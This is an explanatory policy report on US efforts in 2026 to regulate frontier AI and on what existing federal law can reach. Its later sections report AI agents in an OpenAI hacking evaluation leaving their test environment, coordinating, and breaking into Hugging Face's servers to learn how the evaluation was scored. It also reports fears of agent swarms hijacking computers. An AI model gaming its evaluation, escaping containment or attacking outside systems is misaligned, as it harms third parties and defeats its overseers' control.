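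If the model's expected benefits are worth $3 billion, it passes. Many people would find that alarming, because the benefits might go mostly to the company and its customers while other people suffered the damage. The bill doesn't specify whose benefits count. No one knows how to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe to within a factor of ten, and in this example the model would fail if the chance were 1 in 50.

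ARI objects that the bill leaves this calculation to companies with a strong incentive to release, although ARI welcomes the power to halt a deployment. The objection seems fair for the initial release, which no outsider has to approve. A full approval system would also have problems. Officials would need a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones and enough staff to run it quickly on models that developers constantly change. They might also block a model for reasons that had little to do with safety.

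The FRONTIER Act is meant to limit that last danger. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency procedure. A company could sue if they tried to do so any other way. Officials might easily avoid this limit by citing a different reason, such as the risk that foreign spies would use the model, but the government would at least have to state and defend its reason.

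### Who chooses the evaluator

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer chooses and pays the organization that judges it. Bond issuers did the same with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. The problem could be worse for AI verifiers because they would have so few possible clients. If five companies needed verifiers, a verifier that lost one client for being too strict would lose a fifth of the possible market.

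The bill would require a verifier to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and would let the Under Secretary order extra assessments. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a good enough remedy. That exception would give verifiers a strong reason to record their concerns. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because victims of a disaster could sue a licensed verifier only for willful misconduct that killed or seriously injured someone.

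Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favors licensed verifiers because they can adapt their methods as the technology changes, whereas technical standards written into a statute would soon be out of date. Trahan's November plan could keep that advantage while taking the choice of evaluator away from the company. It would depend on the government to assign evaluators well, and an administration that wanted to go easy on a developer could assign it a lenient one. Even so, assignment seems better than letting each company choose its own evaluator.

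Under the Warner and Hawley-Blumenthal bills, the government would do the testing. This makes the most sense for weapons, because the Department of Energy runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and few private firms could lawfully hold the information needed to check whether a model reveals bomb designs. Government testers are less suited to judging a company's internal management, which requires people on the premises for long periods. Klobuchar wants any Senate deal to require developers to work with government experts to test their models. Stan reported that the main dispute in the talks was over who should do the testing.

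### Floor or ceiling

The June draft would have placed broad but temporary limits on state AI laws. According to a question-and-answer sheet from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), it would have overridden California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, the state's law on watermarking AI-generated media. Neither law is mainly about catastrophic risk.

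The FRONTIER Act's limits on state law would be narrower but permanent, covering only disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the bill's targets. The sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), justifies a single standard as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations".

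That is a reasonable aim, since filing the same incident report in three formats for three states adds cost without much safety. But the clause, strangely, protects every AI developer, including those too small for the federal duties. If a company trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, the act would not require it to disclose anything about catastrophic risk, and no state could either.

Preemption would presumably begin on the day the president signed the bill, which sets no later date. Federal safety frameworks would not be due for another year, and the top tier's assessments would start up to a year after the first verifier got a license. In the meantime, states could not enforce their own framework requirements. Congress could easily fix this gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties took effect.

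The clause would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could argue that duties already in force when Congress acted are not new, which would preserve the laws the sponsors meant to displace. Whistleblower protections are not among the three subjects, so state versions would probably survive, but employees in states without them would get no such protection from the federal bill.

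Trahan's floor would avoid most of these problems, because a state could cover smaller developers or keep its own law in force until the federal system was ready. But companies would have to comply with both sets of rules. Congress could reduce that burden without imposing a ceiling by requiring states to accept a copy of the federal report whenever it contained the information their laws require.

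## Why Congress has not passed a frontier AI law

Congress was under unusual pressure to act in September 2026. Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had said publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes a week of new bipartisan proposals that followed. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that heads of AI companies were also asking for regulation. Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House, but they did not pass a frontier AI law.

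The rules of Congress made it easy to do nothing, but two other causes seem more important. The president and the Speaker of the House did not want binding duties, and many of the lawmakers who did want them disagreed about what should happen to state laws. Money may have mattered too, though its effect is much harder to show.

### Committees, the 60-vote threshold and the Speaker

A bill normally starts in a committee, whose chair decides whether to hold a markup, the session in which members amend a bill and vote on it. Frontier AI does not fall clearly under any one committee, and a bill can stall in each committee that handles it. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees. In the Senate, one bill would assign testing to the Department of Energy and another would assign it to the National Security Agency, and different committees oversee those agencies.

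By September, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were leading the main Senate effort. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on September 29 that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said the two sides had not agreed on a text, so any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and January. He said this frustrated him.

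Republicans had a majority on the committee and could have approved a bill there without Democrats. But most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats, so a bill that only Republicans supported would have been seven votes short. Budget bills can avoid this threshold, but only for provisions that are mainly about spending or revenue, and it would be very hard to argue that a duty to test AI models meets that condition.

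The threshold is an obstacle even though no frontier bill has advanced far enough to fail because of it. Its main effect is to discourage leaders from spending scarce floor time on a bill that looks likely to lose. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told reporters he didn't see a proposal that was going to get a vote, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

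It also can't explain the House, where a simple majority is enough. The Speaker largely controls which bills reach the floor, and Mike Johnson signaled that the House would take no action on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards. A majority of members can force a vote against a Speaker's wishes by signing a discharge petition, but that would have required some Republicans to defy their leader weeks before an election.

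Congress sometimes passes large bipartisan laws under the same rules. Solender lists three from 2021 and 2022: a $1.2 trillion infrastructure law, a $280 billion law on semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades. He argues that cooperation tends to revive after a crisis. The AI warnings of September 2026 were alarming but mostly about what might happen later, and the incidents so far had done little visible harm to voters.

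The delay began before Trump's second term. In 2023, Chuck Schumer, who led a Democratic Senate, gathered lawmakers and technology executives to plan a response to AI, but Congress passed no law imposing safety duties on developers. John Thune and Klobuchar got an earlier AI accountability bill through committee in the last Congress, and it also never became law. This history suggests that removing one opponent in 2025 would not have been enough to pass a law. It doesn't show what a fully Democratic Congress would have done, because Republicans controlled the House for most of that time.

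### What the floor objections prove

Senators can skip almost all of this procedure by unanimous consent. One senator asks the Senate to pass a bill at once, without a recorded vote, and the bill passes unless another senator objects. The Senate handles a great deal of uncontroversial business this way.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried this on September 16 with a bill that would make AI companies build a way to shut down a rogue system. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) calls it the AI Emergency Button Act. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. The next day, he said that imposing rules on a whole industry in a single day of floor business would be "crazy" and that Congress should first hear from people in the industry, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*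 (2026).

Mark Warner made a similar request on September 29 for his AI Safety Board bill, and this time Cruz objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, presented AI as a race with China, and said Congress should not legislate hastily.

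These objections show that at least one senator was unwilling to let each bill pass that day without debate, but not how many would have voted against it. Warner's bill did not have a number yet, so a senator could have supported its aims and still wanted time to read it. Once one senator had objected, other opponents had no need to speak, so the silence of the rest doesn't show whether they supported the bills.

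The senators who made the requests gave conflicting accounts of how much support they had. Warner told the Senate he had not spoken to any member of either party who thought Congress didn't need to act. Kennedy told Fox News there was "no appetite in my caucus" to do anything. Both could be right if many Republicans agreed that something should happen but disliked every specific proposal. Kennedy's remark is probably the better guide to the votes, since a sponsor has reason to exaggerate support and he did the opposite. It also fits Roll Call's report that Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch on September 15, at the height of the alarm.

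Objections did not always follow party lines. On September 30, the day after he stopped Warner's bill, Cruz blocked a bill from Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The Senate still passed two of Warner's other bills at about the same time, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

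A request that is almost certain to fail can still be useful to its sponsor, because it forces an opponent to object by name and give reasons in public. Cruz said he was still working with Thune and Klobuchar on a federal law on catastrophic risk, so he was not rejecting the idea. His objection was largely about who would hold the power and what would happen to the states.

### Preemption as the price of federal duties

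The obvious bargain is for developers to accept federal safety duties and for states to give up their own rules. Companies would get one set of rules, and supporters of regulation would get protection nationwide instead of in a few states. Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft offered a version of this, limiting preemption to three years and exempting state laws about how people use AI.

The bipartisan draft AI bill satisfied few of the groups whose support it needed. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labor unions, consumer advocates and a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, even though three of its six sponsors were Democrats. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry groups opposed it too, but still called it the best chance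 so far for significant federal action.

Democrats split partly over how much they valued the state laws they would be giving up. Tech Times noted that the sponsors spoke of "federalizing" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that critics saw little difference between this and abolishing them. Because the draft would also override state laws on matters such as training data, a union or consumer group could lose a law it cared about in exchange for audits of biological weapons risk that it cared about less.

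Democrats' distrust of the administration was probably a bigger problem. State duties already exist, and state attorneys general can enforce them. The new federal duties would depend on an administration whose president had said that AI needed no guardrail except a strong president. A Democrat could think the federal text was better than California's law and still refuse the exchange, because preemption would take effect whether or not federal officials carried out the rest of the law.

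Industry's opposition suggests that preemption alone was not enough to win its agreement either. Three years is a short time for a company planning data centers, and the audits would have been a new requirement. A company had reason to wait if it expected a better offer later, or expected the courts or the president to weaken state laws anyway.

Congress had already rejected preemption without substantial federal duties twice in 2025, once in the Senate by 99 votes to 1. So neither side could get what it wanted alone, which usually makes a compromise more attractive. But both sides could accept having no federal law, because supporters of regulation kept the state laws and opponents avoided federal duties. A compromise therefore had to be better than the existing situation for both sides.

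The positions were somewhat flexible. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, so she might accept it with a strong one. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI, even though the commission had rejected her draft. Trahan's switch to a federal floor in November made the proposal easier for Democrats to support, but it also removed much of what Cruz and the White House wanted from a deal.

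This seems to be the best explanation of why lawmakers who agreed on testing or incident reports still failed to pass a law requiring them. It explains less about Johnson and Trump, who in September opposed any new duties for developers.

### Would rules cost the lead over China?

Johnson said that companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its lead over China. Cruz has also described AI as an economic and ideological race. The worry is reasonable, because the first country to build very powerful AI might gain a lasting military advantage, and a rule that delayed American developers by six months would not delay Chinese ones.

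But Johnson's argument is mainly against stopping development, and few of the bills would do that. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, officials could halt a model only in an emergency. Writing a safety framework and hiring an auditor would cost money, but very little compared with the billions the largest developers spend. The argument is much stronger against a law that would let officials hold back models for long periods, which the Senate negotiators were considering.

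Some rules could also protect the American lead over China. Warner's board would set security controls for developers, which could make it harder for a Chinese company to steal an American model and avoid the cost of training its own. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has called for mandatory testing before deployment on national security grounds.

China regulates AI, although Trump wrote in September that President Xi had announced China would do nothing to stand in its way. Since 2023, China has required many companies that offer generative AI to the public to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Those rules are largely about political content, so they aren't evidence that strict safety rules are harmless, but China evidently doesn't believe that every requirement will make it lose the AI race.

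### Would rules come too early?

Paul's objection, and part of Cruz's, was about timing. Researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous capabilities, and a test that Congress wrote into law in 2026 might be useless by 2028. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, wanted the industry to develop its own standards first, after which Congress "could codify some of them". In the commitment they signed on September 29, Trump and the executives similarly said that it might make sense to turn the companies' steps into laws "over time".

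However, a law doesn't have to contain the tests. Even without a settled science of measurement, it can require a company to report accidents, protect employees who speak up, or give outsiders access. For rules that do depend on measurement, it can tell an agency to write standards and revise them. Warner's bill would have done this, and Cruz then objected that the bill gave the agency too much authority. It is hard to satisfy both complaints, since either Congress or an agency has to write the details.

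Waiting is also risky. In a letter to congressional leaders, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal argued that recent incidents, in which groups of AI agents hacked into public websites, had removed any doubt about the danger, and that industry-led evaluations were "not enough". Paul is right that a bill affecting a whole industry deserves hearings, but Congress had had three years to hold hearings and write a bill.

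### Are companies able to regulate themselves?

Trump gave the most sweeping answer, calling the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" and writing that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Johnson praised the executives' statement of principles, which described internal controls and outside review, but he did not commit to any legislation.

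Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, replied on the Senate floor that some of the companies were heading toward the biggest stock offerings in history, and that he doubted they would voluntarily limit themselves when they could maximize their value. He said the question was not whether any particular executive was trustworthy.

Schatz seems to have the stronger argument. Even a conscientious company has trouble slowing down alone, because its customers and investors can move to a competitor that doesn't. A rule that applies to every competitor removes much of that disadvantage. The case for self-regulation would be stronger if the dangers fell mainly on the companies themselves, as the cost of a failed product does, but a cyberattack or an epidemic would mostly hurt other people.

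### Developers who ask for regulation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made one of the most detailed requests from inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

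Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, with access similar to an employee's, and check whether the company kept its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic on its own committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of the other frontier companies. Amodei wrote that some forms of the second step would be legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

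Critics say such requests serve the companies that make them. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue "regulatory capture," in which an industry gets the government to write rules in its favor. A company with thousands of employees can afford compliance costs that would bankrupt a startup, and Anthropic would already be paying for its evaluators when the law required its competitors to do the same.

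This charge looks weak when applied to the evaluators. They would work in frontier companies, which are Anthropic's largest rivals, and a startup far from the frontier would not need any. The FRONTIER Act's audits likewise start only after a developer has spent $1 billion. The charge would be much stronger against a law that had no size threshold or required a license to train even modest models.

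If the leading AI companies agree to limit how fast they improve their models, they may also preserve their current ranking and their lead over newcomers. Competition law is normally meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. The safety argument for a limit could still be sound, but this conflict of interest is a good reason for a public authority, rather than the companies, to set the limit.

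Sacks thought rules would help the leading firms, but Trump concluded from the same requests that strong rules would ruin them. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Each could be right about a different law, so judging a particular bill requires reading its text.

Motives are also a poor test of whether a rule is wise. Outside inspection may be worth having even if a company proposes it out of self-interest. But the requests are weak evidence of support in Congress, because companies find it easier to call for regulation in general than to endorse a specific duty with a penalty attached. The June draft contained specific duties and drew industry opposition.

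### Money and public opinion

Both sides have raised political money. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favors light national rules and opposes separate state ones, launched in August 2025. Its early backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it reported raising $125 million by the end of 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. These figures predate most of the midterm campaign, so the final totals are almost certainly higher.

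Companies also lobby Congress directly. Meta reported about $26 million in federal lobbying for 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million. Meta's figure covers many other subjects, including children's online safety. Federal disclosure forms do not divide spending by issue, so they do not show how much a company spent lobbying on frontier AI rules, or how much of that went to opposing them.

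The evidence does not show that the spending caused the lack of a law. A committee may give money to a candidate because the candidate already agrees with it. Researchers would normally look for lawmakers who changed their votes after they or their opponents received money, but none of the frontier bills has had a recorded floor vote.

Much of the industry wanted Congress to override state laws, and Congress refused, so political money could not buy everything its donors wanted. But blocking a bill is much easier than passing one, because it may take only a reluctant chair or a few nervous members. Influence of that kind would be hard to detect, since voting records don't show when a lawmaker decides not to sponsor a bill for fear of a hostile advertising campaign. Money probably raised the political risk of supporting strict rules, but there is little basis for saying by how much.

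Most Americans favor regulating AI, at least in general terms. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults, 58 percent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of just over 3,000 adults, 80 percent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred developing it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules.

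Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, and in September Roll Call described the public as growing more skeptical of AI. The Gallup question is the more useful of the two because it includes a trade-off. But it combines catastrophic risk with data security, a much more familiar concern, and a smaller majority might have favored safety rules if the question had weighed them against losing the lead to China.

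These numbers make it hard to argue that Congress held back because voters opposed regulation. But they don't show that voters would punish a member for inaction, since someone can tell a pollster that AI needs rules and then choose a candidate based on food prices. Party leaders could therefore ignore a large majority with little electoral risk, at least while AI was not among the main issues in an election.

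### What the 2026 midterms change

Democrats won both chambers in November, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). From January 2027 they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. Johnson will no longer control the House agenda, and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. Cantwell, who is in line to succeed Cruz, has called for strong federal standards with independent testing. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that AI industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress.

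AI safety became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. In a letter published on November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen, for a plan to regulate AI from their first day (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted support for outside evaluators, measures against cyber and biological risks, and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He also suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without human direction.

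Van Hollen replied with a plan to require independent evaluations of the leading companies and make developers liable for the risks they create. Schumer won the vote for majority leader on December 1, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026).

Hickenlooper also proposed a Select Committee on AI, a special panel with its own staff and resources. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, had called for a bipartisan one in September, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). Such a committee could address divided jurisdiction. Its members could follow AI full time, whereas the Commerce Committee also handles airlines, fisheries and broadband.

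The objections to a select committee are mostly practical. It could send bills to the floor only if the Senate gave it that power, and existing chairs who agreed to this would lose some of their own authority. Without that power, it could hold hearings and write reports, but its proposals would go back to the same committees. Setting it up and hiring staff would also take up part of a two-year Congress that already has several drafted bills. Hickenlooper said it would complement the existing committees. That would reduce their resistance but leave the division of work largely unchanged. Van Hollen preferred a joint committee, together with stronger oversight by existing committees. A joint committee might help the House and Senate agree on a text, but its powers would also have to be settled.

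None of these panels would change the number of votes a bill needs. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even if all 56 supported a bill, they would need four Republicans to end debate. Hawley and Kennedy are plausible candidates, given the bills they have sponsored, but Democrats would still need two more. Democrats may not all agree, either. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers "all over the map" even within their own parties.

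The president's veto is a higher barrier. Overriding one takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Fifty-six Democratic senators would need 11 Republicans to join them. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote threshold with a simple majority, but a bill that passed the Senate with 51 votes would still be 16 short of the 67 needed to override a veto.

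Trump may be less firmly opposed than his September posts suggest, since two weeks later he signed a document that contemplated turning the companies' commitments into law. He could also find it awkward to veto a larger bill, such as the annual defense bill, over a section on AI testing. But the veto gives him a strong bargaining position, and his administration has long wanted to override state AI laws. Democrats have just won the power to write a federal bill, though he may sign it only if it contains the ceiling many of them rejected in June.

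## What general federal law can reach

Even without a frontier AI law, federal officials can act against a company that deceives its customers, misleads its investors or hacks into someone else's computers. They can also restrict exports and choose what the government buys. A break-in in the summer of 2026 shows the extent of these powers.

That July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation on a hacking evaluation began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reported that OpenAI disclosed "an unprecedented cyber incident" in which two of its models had left their test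 environment and reached Hugging Face's servers.

### Broken promises and the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in most industries. Under a policy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

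Suppose a developer states on its website that it tests every model for hacking ability before release, then skips the tests to meet a launch date. The claim is specific and false, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. A statement like "We take safety seriously" would be much harder to prosecute because it contains no fact to disprove. Companies therefore have a reason to make vague promises or none at all. A developer that regrets a promise can usually withdraw it before changing its behavior.

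A practice can be unfair even if the company made no promise about it. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC has used this test against companies with poor data security, and in 2015 a federal appeals court allowed it to do so in its case against the Wyndham hotel chain. The FTC could argue by analogy that running hacking agents in a test environment that doesn't fully contain them is unfair.

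That theory is plausible, but a court might not uphold an order based on it. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain a "reasonable" security program, because the order was too vague to enforce. An order to develop models safely would have the same defect. The FTC would have to name specific measures, and there is no binding federal standard for frontier developers that it could draw on.

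The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It can order the company to stop, and its settlements often last 20 years and require regular outside assessments. The penalty for breaking such an order is more than $50,000 per violation. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken a 2012 privacy order. One broken safety promise could therefore put a developer, but not its competitors, under long-term supervision.

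Section 6(b) of the same Act also lets the FTC demand written reports from companies without accusing them of anything. In September 2025, it sent such demands about companion chatbots to seven companies, including OpenAI. It could ask frontier developers about testing and containment in the same way, and this power, unlike the one in the Defense Production Act, does not expire. The administration has shown more interest in reducing the FTC's oversight of AI. Its 2025 AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC orders that burden the industry, and that December the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, the maker of a writing tool that could generate fake reviews.

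In the Hugging Face case, a deception claim would require a false or misleading statement by OpenAI, perhaps about how it contained its tests. An unfairness claim would require an injury to consumers. Hugging Face is a business, but the FTC sometimes treats small businesses as consumers, and harm to the platform's users could also count. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls violated the state's consumer protection laws, according to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. The FTC could investigate much the same question under federal law, but it has not announced an investigation.

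### What investors can enforce

Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about the material risks of the investment, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Alphabet and Meta have done this for years, and Anthropic made securities filings in the fall of 2026. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models is a clear example of a material risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites unrebutted evidence that the government's measures, if reinstated, would reduce the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

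A safety failure can also be material, and a company takes a legal risk if it describes a failure that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet over reports that omitted a bug Google had already found, which had exposed users' data. A developer might face a similar suit if it warned that its agents "could" escape a test environment when some already had.

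The Securities and Exchange Commission can investigate false statements and seek penalties for them. Investors who bought shares in a public offering can recover losses caused by a false registration statement without proving that the company meant to mislead them. In most other fraud suits, investors must prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that they relied on the statement, and that the falsehood caused their loss.

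None of this lets investors insist on safer models. A developer could tell them that its next model might help terrorists build a weapon, explain what a disaster would do to the share price, and release the model anyway. It would have met its duty as long as the disclosure was complete and accurate. Harm to other people matters in securities law only to the extent that it affects the value of the investment. Candid filings might still influence insurers, lenders and employees, but the effect is hard to predict.

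Public companies must also report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule covers threats to the company's own systems and data, so an attack by its agents on someone else's servers might not count. METR mentions a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which was outside the scope of its investigation but would fit the rule better. But a company that isn't registered with the Commission has no duty to file such a report.

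### Hacking by an agent nobody instructed

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. The Justice Department can prosecute, and the victim can sue for its losses. If an OpenAI employee had ordered the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers, the case would be fairly simple, because the agents would have been the employee's tools.

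METR describes agents that started the attack while trying to cheat on their evaluation. Their recorded reasoning included statements that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. If a human employee had written that, it would be strong evidence of intent. But the law applies to people and organizations, not models, so a prosecutor would have to show that a human had the intent or attribute the agents' conduct to OpenAI.

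One way would be to show that staff knew about the attack while it was happening, between July 11 and the next day, when it wound down. If someone at OpenAI had noticed it and deliberately let it continue, a prosecutor could argue that this person had joined in. OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble because it was testing these models for their ability to hack, but carelessness would not be enough, since the Act requires the access itself to be intentional. Recklessness matters only to how the law treats damage caused after an intentional break-in.

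A prosecutor might instead compare the agents to employees. Companies can be guilty of crimes that employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. Courts have not settled whether this rule covers software that acts without instructions. The comparison is also awkward here, because the agents were trying to defeat a test that OpenAI had set for them.

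If courts reject the comparison, companies could give agents more and more independence without criminal liability for break-ins that no human chose. If courts accept it, a developer that took every reasonable precaution could still be guilty of hacking because of an accident. Negligence law usually handles accidents better because liability depends on whether the precautions were good enough. But Congress barred civil suits under this Act over "negligent design or manufacture" of software, so a victim who wants to argue that a developer was careless has to rely mainly on state law.

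Hugging Face could still try a civil suit under the Act if it could prove intent and at least $5,000 in losses, which can include the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. It generally has two years to sue, which gives it until about July 2028. There is no public sign that it has sued, or that the Justice Department has brought charges.

### Export controls on chips and models

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for sending sensitive technology abroad. For AI chips, one of the main tests is a score that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

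989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Chips that score 4,800 or more need a license for export to China and a number of other countries. Commerce had generally presumed that it would refuse licenses for buyers in China, but in January 2026 it began to consider chips scoring below 21,000 case by case, subject to a limit on memory bandwidth and conditions on security and sales volume. The change made Nvidia's H200 eligible for case-by-case review, but not its faster Blackwell chips.

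Chip export controls affect who can train a frontier model in other countries. An American developer can buy as many chips as it can afford for a data center in Texas without telling the Commerce Department what it will train on them or how it will test the result.

In practice, no general licensing threshold has applied to model exports since Commerce abandoned the diffusion rule in May 2025. Older restrictions still apply to exports that a company knows will support uses such as chemical or nuclear weapons programs. Commerce can also tell an individual company that it needs a license, which lets the department act quickly and without a published standard. Its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed how much that power could disrupt a developer's business.

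Companies have strong reasons to obey such orders. A willful violation can lead to a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Congress also exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual court review of agency action, so a developer that thinks an order is unreasonable may have to argue that the order is unconstitutional or plainly beyond the department's authority.

Even so, export law is poorly suited to safety. An order can keep a model away from foreign users while Americans continue to use it, but a model that can design a pathogen is dangerous wherever it is used. The law also has little bearing on the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve selling chips or sending a model to a foreign customer.

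### The government as a customer

As a buyer, the federal government can ask for safety measures that no law requires. Two April 2025 memos from the White House budget office set rules for how agencies buy and use AI, and require them to test "high-impact" systems before relying on them. A system is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Civilian agencies must run these tests themselves, for their intended use. A developer that dislikes an agency's terms can turn down the sale and still release its model to everyone else.

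The biggest fight over contract terms so far was about removing restrictions. The Defense Department, now styled the Department of War, has used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company for up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

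That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind.

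At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense.

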